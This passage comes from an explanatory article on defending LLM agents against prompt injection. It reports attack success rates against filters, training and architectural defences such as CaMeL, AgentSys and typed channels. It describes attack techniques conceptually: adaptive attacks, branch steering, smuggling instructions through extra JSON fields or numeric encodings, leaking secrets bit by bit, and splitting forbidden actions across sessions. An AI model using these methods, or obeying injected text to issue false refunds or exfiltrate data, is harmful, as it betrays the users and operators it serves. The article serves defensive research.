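| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
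| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The fixed figures are from the retest. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. The researchers tested the remaining four defences on other tasks. They got past StruQ (another training defence) and Data Sentinel in every case they tried, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it caught almost all attacks. Against the two jailbreak defences, their attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time for RPO and 100% of the time for Circuit Breakers.

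A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look more effective than it is. The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, so any filter tested with that model would have shown a 0% attack success rate. Adaptive attacks on the same undefended model succeeded 75% of the time.

Some defences did help. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a larger budget could overcome these defences. Some filters also interfered with ordinary work, much like false alarms from pickle scanners. Protect AI and PIGuard each reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

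#### The human testers

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and an automated attack both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all of them, and the automated attack succeeded in 69%. Of the three participants who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the automated attack. The participants' perfect collective score is therefore due in large part to the number of people trying, whereas the automated attack ran only once on each scenario.

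The competition also shows that judging a defence by the share of attacks it stops can give a different result from checking whether any succeed. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. A developer could fairly say that MELON stopped nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but one success may be enough for an attacker who wants to steal a password.

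Nasr and colleagues deliberately made the tests hard. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and in the filter tests their automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers could not see. Their results show that these defences can fail, but not how often they would fail against ordinary criminals.

#### Later comparisons

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The researchers took the most successful attack of each kind against each defence and averaged the results. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The real gap may be even smaller, because the fixed test covered 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable.

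*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a defence that did withstand an adaptive attacker. The attacker used more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from models in nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was unusually well defined, because its developer can know in advance which secrets must not appear. The teapot shop has no such list for fraudulent refunds, which may look exactly like genuine ones.

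### Measurements on current models

Newer models resist injected instructions much better than those Nasr and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has some of the strongest figures. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, tested the model with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, the chance with 15 attempts was 4.1%. For most models from other developers, the chance with 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

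Anthropic's filters for prompt injection were off during this test, so the result suggests that the model itself has improved. But the attackers could not adapt to the model, because Gray Swan had collected the attacks in earlier competitions against other models and chosen those that worked on several. Anthropic leaves out models that people targeted in those competitions, because they typically do worse on attacks tailored to them. The 1.0% is therefore good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists reused attacks, but weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who studied it.

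The 0.5% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Participants could adapt their attacks because they saw the agent's responses, although they didn't know which model they were attacking. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model resisted every attack. If participants had divided those attacks evenly among the models, a 0.5% success rate would still mean about 100 successful attacks against one model.

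#### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Nasr and colleagues drew a lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Only attacks that kept improving along with the model gave meaningful protection when used in training. OpenAI has since applied this idea on a large scale by training GPT-5.6 using GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learned by competing against models learning to resist it. GPT-Red found successful attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and outperformed human testers. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far, but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

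Their attacker could change only a single tool result or a few ordinary files. It could not edit the instruction files that an agent loads at the start of a session, which the memory attacks on Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw altered. This kind of training may not protect an agent whose own instructions have already changed.

The most demanding recent test comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail less than 1% of the time on attacks reused from human competitions. They then ran an adaptive automated attacker on 100 new scenarios. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

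| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until the researchers used an equally capable model to attack it. An unchanged defence can therefore become less effective as attackers gain access to better models.

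The test results are hard to translate into real risk for two reasons. Google's external filters were off, as Anthropic's were, and the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. A model that follows a harmless injected instruction might still refuse a plainly harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for this reason, to measure whether models follow instructions from the wrong source. They add that an attacker might still cause harm by combining such harmless-looking steps.

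### A report of complete protection

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported in August 2025 that four layers of defence had stopped every attack on an agent that tests computer systems for security flaws. Such an agent is an attractive target, since it can run commands and routinely connects to hostile servers. The layers were:

1. The agent runs in a sandbox.
2. A filter on incoming web content looks for known injection patterns and labels the rest as data.
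3. Another check stops the agent from writing certain kinds of suspicious script.
4. Pattern matching and an AI model examine what enters the agent, and further checks block dangerous commands on the way out.

The researchers wrote 14 attacks and ran each one ten times. Without protection, 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded, compared with none when protection was on. The checks added an average of about 12 milliseconds, and the reported false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

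The test used a fixed set of attacks, and the same team built both the attacks and the defence. Several of the checks look for patterns in those attacks. The result shows that the team fixed the problems it knew about, but not whether an attacker who saw the new checks could get past them. The fixes were still worthwhile, because the attacks had got past the product's earlier protections. Zhang and colleagues' Java blocklist also stopped every attack it was written for, but a newer chain got past it in some applications.

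Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that their protections have an "inherent fragility" and that new model abilities may create ways around them. The sandbox is less exposed to this problem because it limits what a successful attack can reach, even if the attack goes unrecognised.

Having several layers helps most when they fail on different attacks. The chance that an attack gets past layers $A$ and $B$ is

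$$P(\text{passes } A) \times P(\text{passes } B \mid \text{passes } A)$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. An adaptive attacker looks for text that both layers miss, so the second layer can miss close to 100% of the attacks that get past the first. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. Anthropic's arrangement may hold up better than two similar filters, because one layer inspects incoming tool results and the other inspects the agent's proposed actions. An attacker would need text that looks harmless and leads to an action that also looks harmless.

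### When a low success rate is enough

Imperfect defences can still be useful. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, training reduced an adaptive attack's success rate from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, and argues that the realistic aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. In their tests, successful automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard.

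Whether extra attempts protect anyone depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding and a chance $d$ of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p + d}$$

With $p$ = 1% and no detection, a patient attacker eventually gets in. If $d$ is 9%, the attacker's chance of ever getting in falls to 10%. David C therefore recommends logging the agent's tool calls, since a run of failed calls may reveal somebody refining an attack.

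Injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so the setting made more difference than the safeguards did.

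An attacker can also avoid detection by practising elsewhere. Anyone can open an account with a popular agent, or download a similar model, and refine an attack where the victim's software can't record the failures. Gray Swan collected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models, so an attack refined on one model can work on another, though Fable 5.1's low score suggests this is getting harder.

Scale also favours the attacker. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. A 0.1% success rate across many different attacks could mean that nearly all of them fail everywhere and one works almost every time, rather than that each works on one inbox in a thousand.

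A low success rate is thus more reassuring for an agent that drafts replies than for one that can empty a bank account. David C advises against using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable, and otherwise favours ordinary code that limits what the agent can do. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has read a customer's email could then do only what the customer could do. In the teapot shop, the rule would have to keep applying as the customer's words pass through the summary and the coordinator to the refund agent.

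## Typed channels between agents: CaMeL, AgentSys and restricted data types

To limit an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it has read, the surrounding software has to track who wrote each piece of text. Some research designs do this. Others reduce the need for tracking by letting only certain kinds of value pass from a model that reads outside text to a model that acts. Both approaches resemble a data-only format such as safetensors, because an attacker can still choose values but has much less influence over what the program does with them.

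Most of these designs build on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model can call tools but never sees outside text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools. The designs differ mainly in what the second model may send back.

### How CaMeL runs a request

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It puts an interpreter, a program that carries out a written plan line by line, between the two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell Bob about a meeting. Simplified, the plan looks like this:

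```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan. It has not seen any of the messages.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages without showing them to the planning model.
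3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reading model, which has to return an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. It also keeps track of any values that the plan later derives from the address.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy. This is ordinary code that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

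Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the agent to delete its files. The message may fool the reading model, but that model can only return an address, and the plan has no step for deleting anything. Microsoft's remedy for BinaryFormatter followed the same principle by preventing incoming data from determining what to build.

The stranger could still get the reading model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The agent would then follow its plan exactly but write to the wrong person. The tags and policies exist to stop this kind of attack. For example, a policy could block messages to any address found in the channel, but that would also block the user's real request, because Bob's address comes from the same channel.

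CaMeL applies its policies to each call as the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs. In one of their examples, a security team's agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached that step, possibly after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and sends the planning model feedback on what to repair.

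### What the protection costs

Two later studies, *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and travel tasks.

| Study | Model | Tasks completed without / with CaMeL | Successful attacks without / with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% / 30.0% | 30.7% / 0% |
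| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% / 30.9% | 41.5% / 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in both studies, but the agents completed about half as many tasks. Hu and colleagues gave the planning model three attempts instead of the usual ten to reduce computation. They put the figure in CaMeL's original paper at about 35%, so having fewer attempts explains only a little of the loss.

The main difficulty is that the planning model has to write the program before anyone has read the data. If the shop's owner asks the agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the planning model can't determine which steps to include. It also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool description in their tests.

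CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. On 112 multi-agent tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL with no policies, so these figures reflect the effect of protecting the plan but not the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching the policies on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

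Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL updates a variable's tag only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether that change happens, an unchanged variable can also reveal the secret, but CaMeL leaves it untagged. CaMeL's tracking also runs inside a loop that retries failed plans and doesn't cover the loop itself, much as Jenkins's check didn't cover its second loader. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

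The researchers' remedy is a new programming language for agents, with an interpreter whose security properties they proved by computer. An agent written in the language, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already recommended replacing CaMeL's version of Python with a language designed for security, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to give strong guarantees about data flow.

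### Carrying the tags to the next agent

CaMeL was built for a single agent. In a three-agent test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, separate copies of CaMeL let planted text through as another agent's instruction. The researchers also proved that this weakness exists in any system that has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can use one call's result in the next call. Some user request will let the untrusted data shape an agent's plan, even if CaMeL protects every agent separately.

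Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into two parts. In the teapot shop, the coordinator might send this to the agent that writes to customers:

```
message:    Email the customer the summary provided.
variables:  customer, summary
```

The receiving agent's planning model can read the message but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter blocks the request if anything in the message depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their tags when they reach the new agent, so its policies can take their origin into account.

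The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate copies turned outside text into another agent's instructions. The second channel lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The zero is weak evidence on its own, because the attacks were a fixed set and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no protection. Better evidence is that the interpreter enforces the separation whether or not a model recognises the attack.

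Untrusted data can still influence which part of a plan the agents follow. Suppose the owner asks the agents to pay any refund that the shop has already agreed to. The plan then needs a step that pays only if the customer's email shows an agreement. A customer who invents an agreement can trigger that payment without adding a step to the plan.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this kind of attack branch steering. For example, an agent might click on a malicious advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried 74 such attacks on the adapted design. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent, so separating the models made almost no difference.

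COBRA, a design by the same researchers, also fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch of the plan may use. It reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, and its reported utility on ordinary tasks was 97%. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, so someone else's attacks would be a harder test.

### AgentSys: declaring the fields in advance

CaMeL's planning model can't change its plan in response to what the reading model finds. AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues published in February 2026, lets the main agent decide each step as it goes, but never shows it a tool's raw output. It works like this:

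1. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares which fields it wants back and their types, such as a name and an email address, both as text.
2. The tool runs, and its output goes to a new worker agent. The worker sees the output, the declared fields and a short list of earlier calls. It doesn't see the user's request or the main agent's context.
3. The worker fills in the fields. If it needs another tool, it can call one and start a worker of its own.
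4. If the worker's call could change something, such as by sending or deleting a message, a checking model must approve it first. This model sees the user's request but no tool output. If it refuses, another model removes instruction-like text from the output and the worker tries again, up to a limit.
5. The worker returns its answer, and AgentSys discards the worker's context.

Discarding the context matters because hostile text that stays in an ordinary agent's context can influence every later step. Wen and colleagues found that, in unprotected tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived with the first result and 15.4% when it arrived with the second.

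With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. The agent completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% without protection, but that difference could be chance because AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks. On Agent Security Bench, 4.25% of attacks against AgentSys succeeded. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the unprotected agent and about half as many as CaMeL.

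Keeping the contexts separate provided most of the protection. Without the checking model and the removal step, only 2.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 56.1% of tasks.

In AgentSys, a worker that has read hostile text may copy an instruction from it into a text field of its reply to the main agent. The main agent checks that the reply is valid JSON, but not that it contains exactly the declared fields. The paper calls the declaration a "best-effort interface contract". The allowlist in Apache OFBiz had a similar gap between the written rule and what the code enforced.

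Wen and colleagues tested this weakness with an attack that asked the worker to add an extra field. The overall success rate rose to 1.4%, and to 2.1% when another model kept refining the attack. On the banking tasks, the refined attack succeeded 6.9% of the time. These rates are still low, but 6.9% would give bank customers reason to worry.

### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows no text fields. The reading agent may send the acting agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list written by the developer. It can group these into records and short lists. The model provider's structured-output feature enforces the format.

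The researchers built three agents to test how much work an agent could do with such limited information. A shopping agent has to learn what customers think of a product without reading their reviews. The reading agent scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the shopping agent receives the median of each score. A scheduling agent receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed set of slots. A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and a list of places to look, with each file identified by number.

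| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without / with restriction | Successful attacks without / with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The first two agents succeeded as often as before, because the information they needed can be expressed as numbers and choices. The third agent succeeded about a third less often, because people explain bugs in ordinary language, and a line number doesn't convey what the program should have done.

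Jacob and colleagues found a way to recover some of that meaning. A planning model that has never seen the bug report writes three possible repair plans. A judge that has read the report compares them and returns only the number of the best one. The acting agent gets a detailed plan in plain English, and the attacker can influence only which of the three plans is chosen.

The scheduling agent also needs some free text, such as where to meet. The reading agent stores this in a variable that the acting agent can put in the calendar but can't read. That protects the acting agent, but another agent that later reads the calendar would see the text and need its own protection.

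### How much an attacker can send

The size of a channel can be calculated. If a field can hold $N$ different values, it can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits. Suppose the teapot shop uses a reading agent to compare delivery quotes on the web. It returns one of five carriers and a price, which is a whole number with 10,000 possible values. Together they can carry

$$\log_2(5 \times 10{,}000) \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

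If the agent instead returned a 500-character note, with 95 possible characters in each position, the note could carry

$$500 \times \log_2 95 \approx 3{,}285 \text{ bits}$$

The smaller channel allows only 50,000 possible replies, so a reply can hold little more information than two characters of text. Each reply is just a carrier and a price, so a hostile website can't use the channel to tell the shop's main agent to email the customer list to a stranger.

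The price may still be false. The website might advertise a price it won't honour, or hidden text on the page might make the reading agent report 100 instead of 900. Either way, the shop would receive a valid reply and book the wrong carrier. To catch the error, the shop would need another source, such as a quote requested directly from the carrier.

The calculation also depends on limiting the size and number of values. A whole number with no upper limit could encode a text of any length, and 211 replies from the small channel could carry as much information as one 500-character note. A model would have to decode the numbers before it could follow them as instructions, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. Jacob and colleagues still limit the length of lists to rule out this kind of attack.

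Small values can also leak secrets. Garby and colleagues discuss FIDES, a design related to CaMeL that has an optional exception for values drawn from a small set, such as true or false. They object that a reviewer examining a particular run can't tell whether such a value was a harmless exception or a leak.

Hu and colleagues tested a channel between these extremes. In their Twin Agent design, the reading agent sends the acting agent short free-text hints about what to do next, and a detector blocks hints that look like injections. They varied the maximum hint length from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through. The design assumes that short injections rarely work on strong models, an observation about current models that could stop being true.

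With hints of up to 100 characters (about 657 bits), a GPT-5.2 agent fixed 62.5% of bugs and resisted every attack in a fixed set. Without protection, it fixed 61.2%, and 97.0% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also designed attacks for this system, and 11 of 232 (4.7%) succeeded. When they reran each of the 11 attacks five times, none worked again, so their earlier success was partly luck.

Jacob and colleagues used the same model on a different selection of bugs from the same benchmark, so the two studies allow a rough comparison. Restricting the channel to numbers and fixed choices reduced the agent's successful repairs by about a third and left no room for a written instruction. Allowing short hints caused no measurable drop in repairs but left a small chance of a successful attack.

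### Bad judgments in valid form

Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent deception. An attacker can still get a reading agent to return a number it would not otherwise have chosen, as long as the number has the right type and falls within the allowed range.

In May 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, proposed judgment integrity as a name for what is missing. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted material the agent has to read and $J(q, d)$ the agent's decision. Let $\delta$ be added material that should make no difference to the correct answer. An agent has judgment integrity if

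$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

for every such addition, where $\oplus$ means adding $\delta$ to $d$. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author writes that leading experts regard the paper as the best in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score. The sentence contains no instruction, and the agent makes no forbidden tool call.

If a carrier advertises the wrong delivery price, even a perfect reader will report it, because the evidence is false. Judgment integrity concerns a different error, where the reader reports a wrong answer although the evidence supports the right one. A typed channel lets both errors through.

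Qu and colleagues say that CaMeL fully protects the agent's instructions and the flow of data between tools, but not the agent's judgment. Garby and colleagues' findings suggest that the flow of data isn't fully protected either. But Qu and colleagues seem right about judgment, because an agent can't review a paper or compare products unless some model reads the material and forms an opinion.

Critics might call judgment integrity too vague to be useful, and Qu and colleagues accept that it is harder to define than the other properties. A developer has to know which additions should not affect the judgment, and reasonable people may disagree about that. For example, praise from experts is weak evidence about a paper, but it is not obviously irrelevant. Judgment integrity is easiest to test where the correct answer is known, but no existing method can guarantee it.

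Developers can still make a bad judgment less damaging. The shopping agent uses the median of many scores, so one manipulated review has little effect if the product has plenty of others. In the tests, the attacker changed only one review per product, but an attacker who could write most of the reviews would control the median.

### Limits on delegated authority

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict what a misled agent can do. Muruaga describes a system that narrows an agent's authority each time one agent delegates to another. An agent's scope $S$ has four parts: the resources $R$ it may use, the types of action $A$ it may take, the classes of data $D$ it may handle, and the pairs of actions $X$ that it may not combine. When an agent with scope $S_1$ delegates to one whose role has scope $S_2$, the second agent may use only the resources in both scopes, $R_1 \cap R_2$. The same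 rule applies to types of action and classes of data. The second agent must also obey the prohibitions from both scopes, $X_1 \cup X_2$. It inherits whatever earlier agents have left of a budget, for instance for irreversible actions.

A gateway outside the models checks each tool call against the scope and against what the agents have already done in the session. The shop could let an agent read customer records or post on a website, but not both in the same session. CaMeL's policies depend on where a value came from. Muruaga's rule is cruder because it ignores the contents of the post, but it doesn't require the gateway to trace every value.

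Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, so the test didn't rely on a model's resistance. In four sets of AgentDojo tasks, data theft and similar attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

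The agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks under the strict rules, and 8.6 points fewer when the researcher simulated a person who approved high-impact calls.

Muruaga proves that the gateway prevents every forbidden outcome if each one requires at least one pair of actions on the list. A blocklist of Java classes has to meet the same condition, and both fail when the list is incomplete. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of the attempts succeeded when one pair was missing.

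The list should be easier to complete than a list of Java classes. Each set of tests needed only six to nine types of action and three to nine forbidden pairs, whereas OFBiz alone has more than 25,000 classes. The other three parts of the scope work as allowlists, so a new tool gives an agent no extra authority until someone adds it to them.

Attacks that need only one permitted action are harder to stop. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded. The false refund is one such attack, because paying refunds is the refund agent's job. The budget could limit how many refunds the agent pays, but it couldn't be used to tell which are genuine. Because the gateway starts a new record for each session, an attacker can also split a forbidden pair of actions across two sessions and could connect them through a poisoned memory.

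### Products in 2026

The evidence for CaMeL, AgentSys and restricted data types comes from benchmarks and simulations, and Muruaga presents no data from systems in everyday use. Developers can already build parts of these designs with commercial models. For example, most providers offer structured outputs, which let a developer declare a field as a number or a fixed choice instead of text.

The security software for OpenClaw, the open-source agent, mostly takes a different approach. Qu and colleagues reviewed five such systems. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox and restricts its network connections, but it doesn't separate instructions from data or track data between tools. IronClaw isolates each untrusted tool and limits which internet addresses it can contact. The other three rely more on auditing add-ons, monitoring and rules about behaviour. Qu and colleagues judged that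 all five reduce the harm a malicious add-on can do, but none fully guarantees the integrity of an agent's instructions, data flow, judgment or tools.

Typed channels also take more work to set up than a sandbox. Jacob and colleagues had to do considerable testing to decide which fields their bug-fixing agent should receive. With CaMeL, someone has to write a policy for each tool, which Qu and colleagues consider impractical when users can choose from many add-ons written by strangers.
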